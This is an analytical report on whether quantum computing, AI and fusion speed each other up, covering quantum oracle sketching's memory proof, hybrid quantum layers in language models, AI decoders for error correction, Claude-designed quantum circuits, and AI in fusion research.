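A quantum computer that trains models no faster than a conventional one could still need less memory or fewer examples, use less energy, make more accurate predictions, or produce data that conventional computers can't calculate. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, warn that telling genuine quantum advantages from illusory ones "remains a formidable challenge". The memory saving has the best support, because it rests on a mathematical proof.

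### A proof about memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can classify and compress huge datasets. A conventional computer that learns from a similar number of examples needs exponentially more memory to do the same. The proof doesn't rely on the usual assumption that certain problems are hard for conventional computers, and it holds even if the conventional computer has unlimited computing time. Several of the researchers, including Hartmut Neven and Ryan Babbush, work at Google, and two have posts at the quantum computing company Oratomic.

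The proof covers solving linear equations and two common tasks in machine learning. In linear classification, the computer gives each feature of an item a weight, adds up the weighted features and labels the item according to whether the total is positive or negative. For a film review, the features are its words and the label indicates whether the reviewer liked the film. In dimension reduction, the computer looks for the combination of features that varies most from item to item, which can help biologists tell one type of blood cell from another.

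Both tasks reduce to linear algebra problems, which quantum algorithms such as HHL can solve in few steps if they can look up the data in superposition. Earlier proposals stored all the data in QRAM to allow these lookups, but Zhao and colleagues' method, quantum oracle sketching, does not store any of it.

The "oracle" is the look-up operation. Take a table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of N addresses. The quantum algorithm needs an operation that reverses the sign of the amplitude at every address marked 1, all at once. An amplitude has a direction as well as a size, and turning it through 180 degrees reverses its sign. The method builds up this turn gradually:

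1. Set aside about log₂ N qubits, which gives one amplitude for each address.
2. Receive one randomly chosen example, consisting of an address and its value.
3. If the value is 1, turn the amplitude at that address by 180 × N/M degrees, where M is the total number of examples planned. Leave every other amplitude alone.
4. Discard the example and take the next one, until M examples have gone by.
5. Use the finished look-up in the algorithm, then build the next look-up from new examples.

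With 1,000 addresses and 100,000 examples, each address comes up about 100 times. Each turn is 1.8 degrees, so the amplitudes at addresses marked 1 turn by about 180 degrees in total. The result is approximate because some addresses will come up 90 times and others 110, but using ten times as many examples makes the error about ten times smaller.

One might expect all these random turns to scramble the quantum state. In most schemes of this kind the errors would compound, and a single look-up would take about N² examples. Here each example affects only one address, so errors at different addresses don't build on each other, and the number of examples grows only in proportion to N. An algorithm that makes Q look-ups with a total error of ε needs roughly:

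examples = N × Q² / ε

Q is squared because a longer algorithm needs more look-ups and each must be more accurate. Zhao and colleagues prove that this dependence is the best possible, and extend the method to lists, matrices and noisy data. To read out the solution, they measure it repeatedly and use the results to build a small ordinary model. That model can label any number of new items, provided each has few non-zero features and isn't too close to the boundary between the two groups.

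### Why streaming matters

A conventional computer can also learn from a stream of data, discarding each example after using it to adjust its weights. But it usually has to store one weight for every feature, while the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

To show that no classical program could always avoid this, Zhao and colleagues constructed data in which each useful fact is scattered over a long stretch of the stream. A classical computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one stretch to the next, so with a small memory it must see many more stretches. Suppose a classical computer needs C look-ups to solve a problem and a quantum computer needs Q. If both see the same number of examples, the classical computer's memory must be at least proportional to C/Q². With a quadratic speed-up, C/Q² is only about 1,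 so the proof doesn't guarantee that a quantum computer would save any memory.

The quantum computer can also need far fewer examples if the data changes over time. For example, film reviewers may adopt new slang while the rule that separates positive reviews from negative ones stays about the same. A conventional computer with too little memory can't combine the old details before they go out of date. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of examples such a computer needs grows faster than any fixed power of N.

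These limits on conventional computers come from specially constructed data, and real data may be easier for them to handle. The quantum method works on any data that meets its conditions, which include few non-zero features per item and a condition number that isn't too large.

Particle physics might be a natural use. Zhao notes in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that the Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one collision in 100,000. A quantum computer could learn from collisions that physicists now throw away, if it could take in the data fast enough. The hypothetical machine that Hoefler and colleagues described takes in one gigabit a second, and a petabyte an hour is about 2,200 times that rate. Developers of language models seldom have this problem, because they store their training text and can read it again.

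### The tests on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on real data, including film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. They found that quantum oracle sketching would need fewer than 60 logical qubits. To perform as well, conventional methods that store all the data needed about a million times as many units of memory, and the streaming methods they tested needed about 10,000 times as many. They counted each logical qubit in the quantum computer, and each stored number in the conventional one, as one unit.

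For classification, the number of qubits follows this formula, with each logarithm rounded up:

qubits = 2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

N is the number of items, D the number of features and s the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data table. For 50,000 reviews containing 100,000 different words, the most common of which appears in 30,000 reviews, the total is 55 qubits. Doubling the whole collection adds only three qubits.

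The researchers did not use a quantum computer in these tests. Nobody can simulate such long calculations on 60 qubits either, so they calculated the exact solution on ordinary computers and relied on their proof that the quantum method reaches it. They gave every method as many examples and as much time as it needed.

The choice of conventional methods also affects the comparison. Two streaming methods that learn which features to keep were up to 7 percentage points more accurate than simpler ones at intermediate memory sizes, but only 0.2 points more accurate at the largest. Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose methods and left techniques designed for a particular dataset to future work.

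### What a smaller memory would be worth

These tests save very little memory. Ten thousand times 60 is 600,000 numbers, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes. Any modern phone has more memory than that. If 60 logical qubits had to reach an error rate of one in a trillion, they would require about 32,000 physical qubits, based on the trend measured on Quantinuum's Helios.

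Running time is the larger obstacle. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that loading takes time proportional to the size of the data, and that a conventional computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. For a rough estimate of how much faster, suppose the algorithm makes 100 look-ups and tolerates a total error of 10%, and the quantum computer spends 10 microseconds on each example.

| Size of the data | Memory a streaming method needs | Examples in one quantum run | Time for one run |
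|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words | 0.4 megabytes | 5 billion | 14 hours |
| A trillion items, a trillion features | 4 terabytes | 10¹⁷ | 32,000 years |

A laptop can fit the smaller classifier in seconds or minutes. Even if each example needed only one operation, a single quantum run would take five times as many operations as IBM plans for Blue Jay, its 2033 machine, and the algorithm has to repeat the run many times to get an answer. At the larger size, the memory would be worth saving, although a single large server can hold four terabytes. But the quantum computation would take far too long. Zhao and colleagues point out that many of the operations could run in parallel, which would shorten the running time but require more qubits.

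For the same reason, one of Zhao's comparisons has little practical meaning. A quantum computer with 300 logical qubits could outperform a conventional computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but Zhao says this would require a universe-sized dataset and the time to process it.

AI developers are short of the fast memory used in AI chips, which mostly holds a model's parameters and the intermediate results of its calculations. Quantum oracle sketching doesn't compress either of these. It fits a linear rule to data, while a language model applies many layers of nonlinear operations. Zhao says the results "do not yet imply immediate utility for modern generative AI".

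### Replies since April

In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), Stefano Markidis of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology accepts the theory but thinks the method is impractical on current machines. Markidis points out that the qubits must hold their state during the whole stream, including any waiting between examples. The examples also have to control a calculation that is already running, whereas most quantum computers accept finished programs and return results afterwards.

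Markidis therefore tested a version that prepares the look-ups on an ordinary computer first. This gives up the memory advantage, but it shows how many examples the method needs. The test matched each of 32 artificial DNA sequences with another from the same family, using the frequencies of short strings of letters. In an ideal simulation, 8,192 examples were enough to find the right family 99% of the time, even though the collection contained 16,288 such strings. So the method can give a useful answer before the look-up itself is very accurate.

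The problem was the length of the circuits. For a smaller test with eight sequences and nine qubits, 1,024 examples compiled into about 398,000 two-qubit operations, even after Markidis combined repeated updates to the same address. At one error per thousand operations, a run would have about 400 errors. A better compiler could help, but it would have to shorten the circuit enormously.

*Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) examines another weakness of quantum memory, which is that reading it destroys the stored state. For one problem about pairs of items in a stream, Voronova proves that answering m questions from a single stored state takes a number of qubits proportional to m, up to a limit. A small memory is enough if the data keeps arriving, because the computer can rebuild the state between questions. Some earlier quantum memory advantages also disappear when the data arrives in random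 order, since a conventional computer then needs little memory too. Zhao and colleagues' tasks already use random examples, so random order doesn't remove their advantage. Their small classical model can also answer many questions without a new quantum state each time.

Other researchers are extending the idea. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) applies it to properties of networks. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026) estimates similar savings on three security datasets, but treats near-term quantum methods as only comparable to classical ones.

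### Small quantum circuits inside AI models

A more direct approach is to put a quantum circuit inside an existing AI model. The circuit rotates qubits by adjustable angles, which a conventional computer tunes much as it tunes a model's weights. These circuits are short enough to run on current machines without error correction.

IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, and the Swiss company QuantumBasel tested quantum fine-tuning on film reviews. In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, Knitter, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They added a quantum circuit of 10 to 18 qubits to classify the sentence as positive or negative. They trained the circuit in simulation, then ran it on IonQ's 36-qubit Forte Enterprise computer.

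With 18 qubits, the hardware labelled 91.2% of 250 test sentences correctly, compared with 89.56% for the better of two simple classical classifiers. The difference is about four sentences, which is less than the uncertainty of about 1.8 percentage points in the hardware's score. The researchers also used the test sentences to choose the settings of an error filter, without which the hardware scored 90.8%. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of qubits, which is mildly encouraging.

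The study's headline figure, a 24% reduction in errors, comes from a noiseless simulation that scored 92.06%. An ordinary computer simulating the same circuit did better than the quantum hardware, so the improvement over the simple classifiers didn't require a quantum computer.

In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues at the Spanish quantum software company Multiverse Computing and the University of Toronto used a much larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. This open model has 30 billion parameters arranged in 48 blocks. They replaced some blocks with a module of 32 separate eight-qubit circuits joined by simple classical layers. One module, with 145,281 adjustable parameters, replaced eight neighbouring blocks, which removed 16% of the model's parameters and kept its performance within about 1% of the original's.

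Those blocks were among the least important in the model, so the researchers also replaced a single block that matters much more. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between nine equally likely tokens.

| What took the block's place | Perplexity |
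|---|---|
| The original block | 8.67 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| The classical layers of the module alone | 12.79 |
| The full quantum module | 9.31 |
| A classical network with about as many parameters | 9.01 |
| The module with no entanglement between its qubits | 8.99 |
| The module with its circuits fixed at random angles | 9.08 |

The quantum module is clearly useful, since the model is much worse without it. But the classical network does slightly better, and so does the module without entanglement, the link between qubits that makes quantum circuits hard to simulate. Even circuits with random angles do as well as the original module, which suggests that most of the learning happens in the classical layer that reads the circuits' output. The last two rows each come from only one or two training runs, so their order means little. Across three training runs and three sets of text, the classical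 network's perplexity was 2.9% to 6.7% lower than the quantum module's.

Amoussou and colleagues then ran the trained circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor. Each token needed three jobs of about a minute and a half, so a 15-token answer took over an hour of processor time. Under a simple model of the hardware's noise, the version that replaced eight blocks did only 1.4% better than one that deleted them. The researchers claim no quantum advantage, but they showed that such a hybrid can run, which was their aim.

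Syfullah and Khalil (2026), in *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?*, report a more favourable result from simulation. They added circuits of four or eight qubits to a small model that judges whether a statement about a picture is true. The best of 16 combinations of circuit and position scored 80.7%, compared with 78.4% when they retrained the whole model classically and 79.0% with a classical method that needs less computation. The lead over the 79.0% result is about 19 of 1,097 questions, and they trained each combination only once, so luck could explain much of it. Replacing early parts of the model with quantum circuits lowered accuracy to between 51% and 55%, little better than guessing.

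### Barren plateaus

Larger circuits might do things that these small ones can't, but they are much harder to train. In many kinds of quantum circuit, slightly changing almost any angle barely affects the error, and the effect shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this flatness a barren plateau, and it prevents the training software from finding which changes would reduce the error.

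Measurement makes the problem worse because each run of a circuit gives a random result, so estimating a gradient of size g takes about 1/g² runs. Suppose the typical gradient is 1/√(2ⁿ) for n qubits. With 8 qubits, the gradient is 1/16, which takes about 256 runs to detect. With 50 qubits, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ runs. At a thousand runs a second, adjusting one angle by one step would take about 36,000 years.

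Hardware noise can also flatten the landscape. *Beyond QAOA* (2026), a review of AI methods for improving quantum algorithms, says AI can suggest better starting angles or reduce the number of runs, but that this doesn't mean barren plateaus have disappeared.

A quantum circuit with a suitable structure can have gradients that are usable for training, but that structure often makes the circuit easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, which removes the reason for using a quantum one. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) gives a mathematical condition that guarantees usable gradients and shows that meeting it doesn't always make simulation easy. Some circuits may therefore be both trainable and hard to simulate, but the paper doesn't claim that any of them is useful.

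Amoussou and colleagues kept each circuit to eight qubits, partly to avoid barren plateaus, so a conventional computer can simulate all the circuits exactly. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids barren plateaus by solving equations directly instead of searching for good angles.

### Energy

Quantum computing companies also suggest that their machines could reduce AI's electricity use. Knitter and colleagues measured the power IonQ's machine drew while running circuits of 10 to 28 qubits. The machine's energy use rose roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, while the energy a GPU needed to simulate the same circuits eventually doubled with each extra qubit. They extended the two trends and estimated that the quantum computer would use less energy than the GPU at about 34 qubits and above.

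The measurements are useful, but simulation is the wrong comparison for someone who just wants to classify a sentence, because the simple classical classifiers do that without simulating any qubits. By the study's rough formula, running an 18-qubit circuit 600 times takes a 5-kilowatt machine about 45 seconds and uses at least 220 kilojoules. At the 20,000 repetitions used in the accuracy test, a single sentence would take about 20 minutes and 1.6 kilowatt-hours. Logistic regression, one of the two simple classifiers, needs about a thousand multiplications for the same sentence, which use a negligible amount of energy.

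Even for simulation, the break-even point depends on the classical method used. A technique called matrix product states can simulate shallow circuits like these without the work doubling for each added qubit. Knitter and colleagues expect the quantum computer to beat that method too at larger sizes, but they base this on scaling formulas, not measurements. To save energy for AI, a quantum computer would have to do a useful task with less energy than the best classical method for that task, and none of these experiments comes close.

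### Simulated molecules as training data

Quantum simulation has a much better theoretical case than quantum language models. Zhao lists code-breaking and simulating quantum materials among the few practical areas with conclusive evidence of a large advantage. Spiropulu and Neven hope that ordinary AI models could be trained on the simulation results and then predict the behaviour of new molecules in a fraction of a second.

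Simulating FeMoCo will have to wait for hardware until at least 2033, when Blue Jay is due. Even then, if each operation took 10 microseconds, a run of a billion operations would last nearly three hours, so one machine could complete about 3,000 runs a year. A single molecule might need several runs. Quantum results would therefore be scarce for a long time compared with the many millions of approximate calculations chemists already have from conventional computers.

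A few thousand results could still be valuable if they were accurate enough. Developers could first train a model on the easily computed approximate data, then use the quantum results to correct it. Conventional methods already give accurate answers for many small molecules, so the quantum computer would contribute most where electrons interact strongly, as they do in metal clusters like FeMoCo. Choosing the molecules, running the simulations and checking some of them against experiments might take one to three years, and training the model a few months more. On this schedule, an AI model with a real advantage from quantum data could appear in the mid-2030s.

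A model trained on a few thousand molecular energies computed by a quantum computer would be better at one part of chemistry. A general-purpose model might use it as a tool, like a calculator, but training the general-purpose model on the same data wouldn't make it better at writing software or planning research. The results could be very useful to chemists but contribute very little to AI progress as a whole.

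### Better materials for chips

Chemistry simulations on quantum computers could help AI by leading to better chips. A simulation might identify a material that leaks less current in a transistor, or one that carries signals between transistors with less resistance. Chip companies would then have to get the material into production. The durations below are rough assumptions.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
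| Find a promising material and check the prediction | 1–2 years |
| Make samples and build test devices | 2–4 years |
| Develop a reliable manufacturing process | 5–8 years |
| Design chips, produce them and install them in data centres | 1–2 years |

If the work began in 2033, the chips would reach data centres between 2042 and 2049. The history of chipmaking suggests this estimate is reasonable. Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, roughly a decade after researchers started serious work on such materials. A new material has to survive hundreds of manufacturing steps without contaminating the rest of the chip and behave the same way in billions of transistors.

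The eventual gain could be substantial. A material that doubled operations per joule would match about two years of efficiency improvements at the recent rate of 40% a year. But only part of that gain would be due to the quantum computer, because researchers are also using conventional simulations and AI models to look for better materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, far more than laboratories could make and test. More accurate predictions from quantum computers would help researchers choose between candidates but would do little to shorten the years of manufacturing work.

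Quantum simulation could help sooner by improving a process that factories already use than by finding an entirely new material. If a simulation showed why a particular insulating layer fails, for example, engineers might be able to change the recipe within a year or two.

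## Whether the three technologies speed each other up

AI already helps researchers build quantum computers, so quantum computers that led to better AI chips would create a feedback loop. Many people who expect the technologies to converge imagine a loop like this, in which AI speeds up research on fusion and quantum computing, the new machines speed up AI, and the better AI speeds up the research even more. In late 2024, Sehila Gonzalez de Vicente of the Clean Air Task Force, an American environmental group, called the relationship between AI and fusion "symbiotic", with AI accelerating fusion's development and fusion supplying AI's electricity (Duckett, *A virtuous circle*). Amazon's cloud computing business sponsored the group's report.

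### Why a loop needs every link

A chain like this forms a feedback loop only if each technology speeds up the next. Computers have made weather forecasts far better, for example, but better forecasts haven't made computers faster. Similarly, AI could help fusion researchers enormously without its own progress speeding up much.

A simple model shows how much the weakest link matters. Suppose something moves AI progress forward by one year. Each year of AI progress brings fusion forward by a years, and each year by which fusion arrives sooner brings AI forward by b years. Adding up all the trips round the loop gives:

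total AI gain = 1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, the original year becomes 1.33 years, so the loop adds four months. But b is probably far smaller. Even in the most favourable case for 2035, fusion would add less than 1% to data centre capacity, equivalent to between two and nine days of AI progress, depending on how fast computing is growing. If b is 0.02, or about a week per year, and a is still 0.5, the loop adds less than four days. Doubling a, the help that AI gives to fusion, would raise this to about a week.

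The loop would also be slow, because a fusion plant takes years to build. AI can improve AI research directly, for instance by writing training code. Each round of that takes weeks or months, so it could repeat dozens of times before one fusion plant opened.

### AI and error correction

The link from AI to quantum computing has the best evidence. Much of it concerns decoders, the classical programs that diagnose errors from failed checks. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network decoder called Cascade. The checks form a regular grid, and repeating them over time adds another dimension. Each layer of the network combines information from neighbouring checks, using the same learned rules everywhere. After about as many layers as the code distance, the network has combined information from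 across the whole code and can estimate whether a logical qubit has flipped.

The Harvard team tested Cascade in simulation on the compact code that IBM has chosen. With a physical error rate of one in a thousand, Cascade left about one error per logical qubit every ten billion cycles. Relay, a recent conventional decoder, left about 17 times as many errors, and BP+OSD, an older method, left about 4,000 times as many.

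The code could correct more errors than researchers had assumed. A code's distance determines the smallest number of errors that can make it fail, but very few patterns of that size do. A good decoder corrects most of the others, so failures usually involve more errors. With Cascade, halving the physical error rate cut logical errors by a factor of about 1,800 over much of the range tested, while the usual rule based on distance predicts a factor of less than 100.

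A better decoder can therefore replace some hardware. On the surface code, Cascade reached an error rate of about one in a billion at distance 15, while a standard decoder needed distance 19. The shorter distance cuts the physical qubits per logical qubit by 38%, from 721 to 449. If engineers doubled the number of qubits every two years, this reduction would equal about 17 months of hardware progress. But an improved version of the standard decoder already does nearly as well. Each increase of two in the code distance cuts errors 8.4-fold with Cascade, 7.8-fold with the improved decoder and 5-fold with the standard one.

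Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per cycle on one Nvidia chip. That is fast enough for machines that use ions or neutral atoms, which allow about a millisecond. Superconducting machines allow about one microsecond, so Cascade is too slow for the IBM hardware that would use the compact code. Gu and colleagues report that Cascade processes data 3,000 to 100,000 times faster than existing decoders, but they ran Cascade on a GPU in large batches and the others on a single processor thread. The startup Iceberg Quantum reports that another decoder takes about four microseconds per cycle in the company's own simulations, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

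A simulated decoder doesn't have to keep up with a running machine. In December, Quantinuum (2026) announced that a GPU had decoded errors on its Helios computer quickly enough to guide a live calculation. The calculation branched seven times depending on measurements, which gave 128 possible paths. In a separate test, decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. At the lower rate, about half of runs would still contain an error after 100 layers.

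The demonstration was small, and the team did the final decoding for its most complex test afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026). It also used no AI model. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) identifies the decoder as BP+OSD, the older method that Cascade easily beat in simulation. The AI industry helped by paying for the development of fast chips, which quantum companies can keep using even if AI models stop improving.

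### Language models that redesign quantum circuits

Quantum programs are wasteful partly because they have to be reversible. An ordinary program can overwrite an intermediate result when it no longer needs it. A quantum program has to undo the steps that produced the result, or the leftover information can spoil the answer. Until then, the result takes up qubits. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to look for more economical designs. The team came from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum computing company QuEra. Its method had four steps:

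1. Describe in plain language what the circuit must calculate.
2. Have Claude write a Python program that builds such a circuit.
3. Test the circuit with a separate program, and multiply its number of qubits by its number of gates to get a cost.
4. Return the result to Claude, which revises the design.

In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published designs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and is hard to perform, using as many resources as several T gates. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that the combined qubit and gate requirement fell by a factor of between 4.1, for a chemistry routine, and more than 9,100, for part of an optimisation algorithm. The optimisation circuit went from about 190,000 qubits to 2,395. Lupa.cz notes that the savings came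 more from new ways of organising the calculation, such as moving data around instead of doing conditional arithmetic, than from trimming individual gates.

The remaining task was modular inversion, which accounts for most of the computation in a quantum attack on elliptic-curve encryption. A classical method called divsteps had seemed impractical for quantum computers because a reversible program would have to store the long series of choices it makes. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* compares this to walking through a maze and using a lot of paper to write down every turn. Claude found a way to work out each choice from the numbers that remain. Its first rules worked for small numbers but failed at the required 256-bit size, so it looked for a more general algebraic rule. The search took 53 hours, and the researchers occasionally prompted it to think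 more broadly.

The headline 17-fold cut in gates for Claude's circuit is relative to the earlier design that used the fewest qubits. Another earlier design used fewer gates than Claude's. The table gives Tuổi Trẻ's figures and the cost calculated from them.

| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
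| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

Schrottenloher's design uses fewer resources overall than Claude's by the evaluator's own measure. Claude's is still useful because it could run on a machine with 1,000 logical qubits, which is too small for Schrottenloher's. Claude also produced other versions that balance qubits and gates differently.

These savings are counted from the circuit designs, which nobody has run on a quantum computer. The evaluator checked the circuits on samples of possible inputs. Claude used the proof checker Lean to prove key mathematical statements, but not the correctness of whole circuits. Some of the savings come from accepting rare failures. For one decoder, Claude reduced a reserve of 665 temporary qubits to 19. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready*, 19 is too few for about one input in 10,000.

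Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) suggests that such savings could bring practical quantum computers sooner. Falling estimates for simulating FeMoCo, the metal cluster that chemists want to study, support this. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers reduced the estimated number of Toffoli gates from about 50 trillion to 340 million, a factor of 4.4 a year. Claude's smallest saving equalled about a year of progress at that rate, although it was for one routine and counted qubits as well as gates. Another fourfold cut would bring FeMoCo below the 100 million operations that IBM plans for its Starling machine in 2029, but Starling's 200 logical qubits would probably still be too few.

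Several other groups have had similar ideas. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) have an agent build the checking program and test it on a solved problem and on deliberately broken answers before the search for new answers begins. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that a language model needed far fewer simulations than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), Google researchers take advantage of circuits that ordinary computers can check. All this work depends on fast, reliable checking, which is easier for a circuit than for a machine.

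AI has also begun to help with hardware. QuEra used Anthropic's models to automate the upkeep of a laser in one of its quantum computers. The first round took weeks and the second took one night, partly because the engineers could reuse safety practices and measurements from the first. In October the US Energy Department awarded $12 million to a team led by Harvard's Mikhail Lukin, a co-founder of QuEra who worked on Cascade and the circuit study. The team will train AI to find the errors that matter most for particular scientific problems and design codes to suit, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026). It plans to test the results on real machines, where Cascade's gains could be larger or smaller than in simulation.

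### AI in fusion research

Fusion researchers have tested AI on real plasmas. In 2022 Google DeepMind trained a controller by trial and error in a simulation, then used it to run the magnets of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The controller had to adjust many magnets at once and respond within a fraction of a millisecond. In 2024 a team led by Princeton researchers used AI on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma to avoid it. Such warnings would be useful in a power plant, since an instability can end in a disruption. But neither experiment used the deuterium–tritium fuel a power plant would use, and better plasma control doesn't solve the problem of neutron damage to the reactor wall.

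The evidence on design is harder to interpret because developers often count ordinary supercomputing as AI. Jaydeep Deshpande, an engineer at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told Duckett that modelling where neutrons go in the SPARC tokamak used to take several weeks and now takes several days. If each round fell from three weeks to three days, ten rounds would take about one month instead of seven. That could save the project a lot of time, but very little if other engineers were waiting for magnets rather than for the results.

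Other claims are still expectations. In January 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that it was working with Siemens and Nvidia on a digital twin of its SPARC fusion machine. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep up to date with data from the real machine. The company hopes to replace years of experiments with weeks of simulation, but SPARC has yet to make its first plasma, so the twin has no data from one. Rick Needham, the company's chief operating officer, told the Clean Air Task Force that the process was cutting the wait for proof of fusion power "from 30 years to 30 months". SPARC's stronger magnets and large budget account for much of that reduction, and Needham's slogan doesn't separate their effects from AI's.

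Jim Gaffney of the laser fusion company Focused Energy uses AI to simulate where different decisions would lead five or ten years later. He thinks his company's approach would be impossible without AI, but he warns that "fusion can't afford many wrong turns." A model that predicts badly outside the range of past experiments could lead a company to spend years building the wrong machine.

### Quantum calculations for a fusion blanket

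Quantum computing might also help fusion directly. Das, Pinheiro Dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Computations on Fusion Blanket Molten Salts*, used an IBM quantum computer to study FLiBe, a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine. FLiBe is a leading candidate for blankets that breed tritium. Tritium in the salt can be electrically charged and held tightly by fluorine, or it can form a neutral gas that moves much faster. To design equipment that recovers the tritium, engineers need to know how much of it takes each form.

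The researchers took nine snapshots of the salt from a conventional simulation, each containing 21 to 23 atoms. They divided every snapshot into fragments centred on single atoms. Ordinary computers solved the small fragments. For the larger ones, a quantum computer using up to 66 qubits generated likely arrangements of electrons, and an ordinary computer calculated the energy from them. The researchers then recombined the fragments.

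This worked well for the fragments, whose relative energies agreed with the best conventional calculation to within 0.7 kilocalories per mole. But dividing the salt into fragments introduced much larger errors, which averaged about 12 kilocalories per mole when the researchers compared snapshots and 110 when they calculated how strongly the salt binds tritium. At the temperature of a working blanket, an error of 12 kilocalories per mole can change the predicted balance between two forms of tritium about 800-fold, compared with a factor of less than 1.5 for an error of 0.7.

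The study therefore gives engineers no new information about how to build a blanket. It shows that the quantum step is accurate enough for now and that researchers should work on the fragments instead. It doesn't show an advantage over ordinary computers, which could analyse the same snapshots without splitting them into fragments. The electrons in these snapshots behaved simply enough for conventional methods to handle well, so the test didn't include the chemistry where quantum computers should help most. Das and colleagues say that useful predictions will need simulations of more than 100 atoms. They hope eventually to train AI models on the results and use those models to search for better salts, which would connect all three fields.

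### How much faster a whole project could go

AI can speed up a project only in the parts where it helps. If those parts take up a share s of the total time and AI makes them k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If design and analysis account for 30% of a ten-year project, making them ten times faster cuts those three years to about four months. The whole project then takes 7.3 years, which is about 1.4 times faster. It would still take seven years if design and analysis were instant.

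| Share that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | New length of a ten-year project | Length if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 9.1 years | 9 years |
| 30% | 1.4 | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Construction will be hard to speed up. Builders still wait years for turbines and transformers, and a better plant design doesn't make concrete set faster. AI could improve the schedule and catch mistakes, but making the work several times faster would probably take capable robots and many more factories.

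Materials testing is slow for a different reason. Researchers can't confirm that a reactor wall will survive five years of neutrons until they have exposed it to a five-year dose. A stronger neutron source could deliver that dose sooner, but someone would have to build it first. AI can help researchers choose which alloys to test, so they may need fewer rounds of testing.

Licensing is partly paperwork, and AI can already draft and check documents. But regulators also need evidence from tests, and the public needs time to respond. Licensing may not be the main delay for fusion anyway. Helion received its radiation licences less than a year after starting work on its Orion site, long before it had a machine to install there.

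AI can probably speed up a larger share of the work in quantum computing than in fusion, since decoders, circuits and calibration are mostly software. If the share were 50% for quantum computing and 30% for fusion, a seven-year programme starting now would take 3.8 years for a quantum computer and 5.1 for a fusion plant. The machine IBM plans for 2033 could then arrive in 2030, and a fusion plant due in 2033 could open around the start of 2032. Companies probably already allow for some help from AI in their schedules, so the real gain could be smaller.

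The formula can also underestimate the benefit, because it assumes that the project keeps the same steps, and a good simulation might remove one. Helion, for example, is on its seventh prototype. If AI let a company safely skip a prototype that would have taken three years, it would save as much time as instant design does in the ten-year example.

### If AI becomes much more capable

Someone who expects AI to advance quickly could object that these calculations assume AI would only speed up engineering work on today's designs. A much more capable AI might invent a quantum training algorithm that needs little data, or a fusion plant that a factory could make in small, identical units. The published estimates would then be out of date, because they cover only known methods and machines.

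The objection is strong, especially for quantum computing. Divsteps looked impractical for quantum computers until Claude found a new approach in just over two days. Human researchers cut the estimated gate count for simulating FeMoCo about 150,000-fold in eight years, and today's estimates could fall further. If AI could make similar progress in one year, a calculation that now seems to need a mid-2030s machine might run on one from 2029. No law of physics rules out a much better training algorithm, and AI can search for one without waiting for new hardware.

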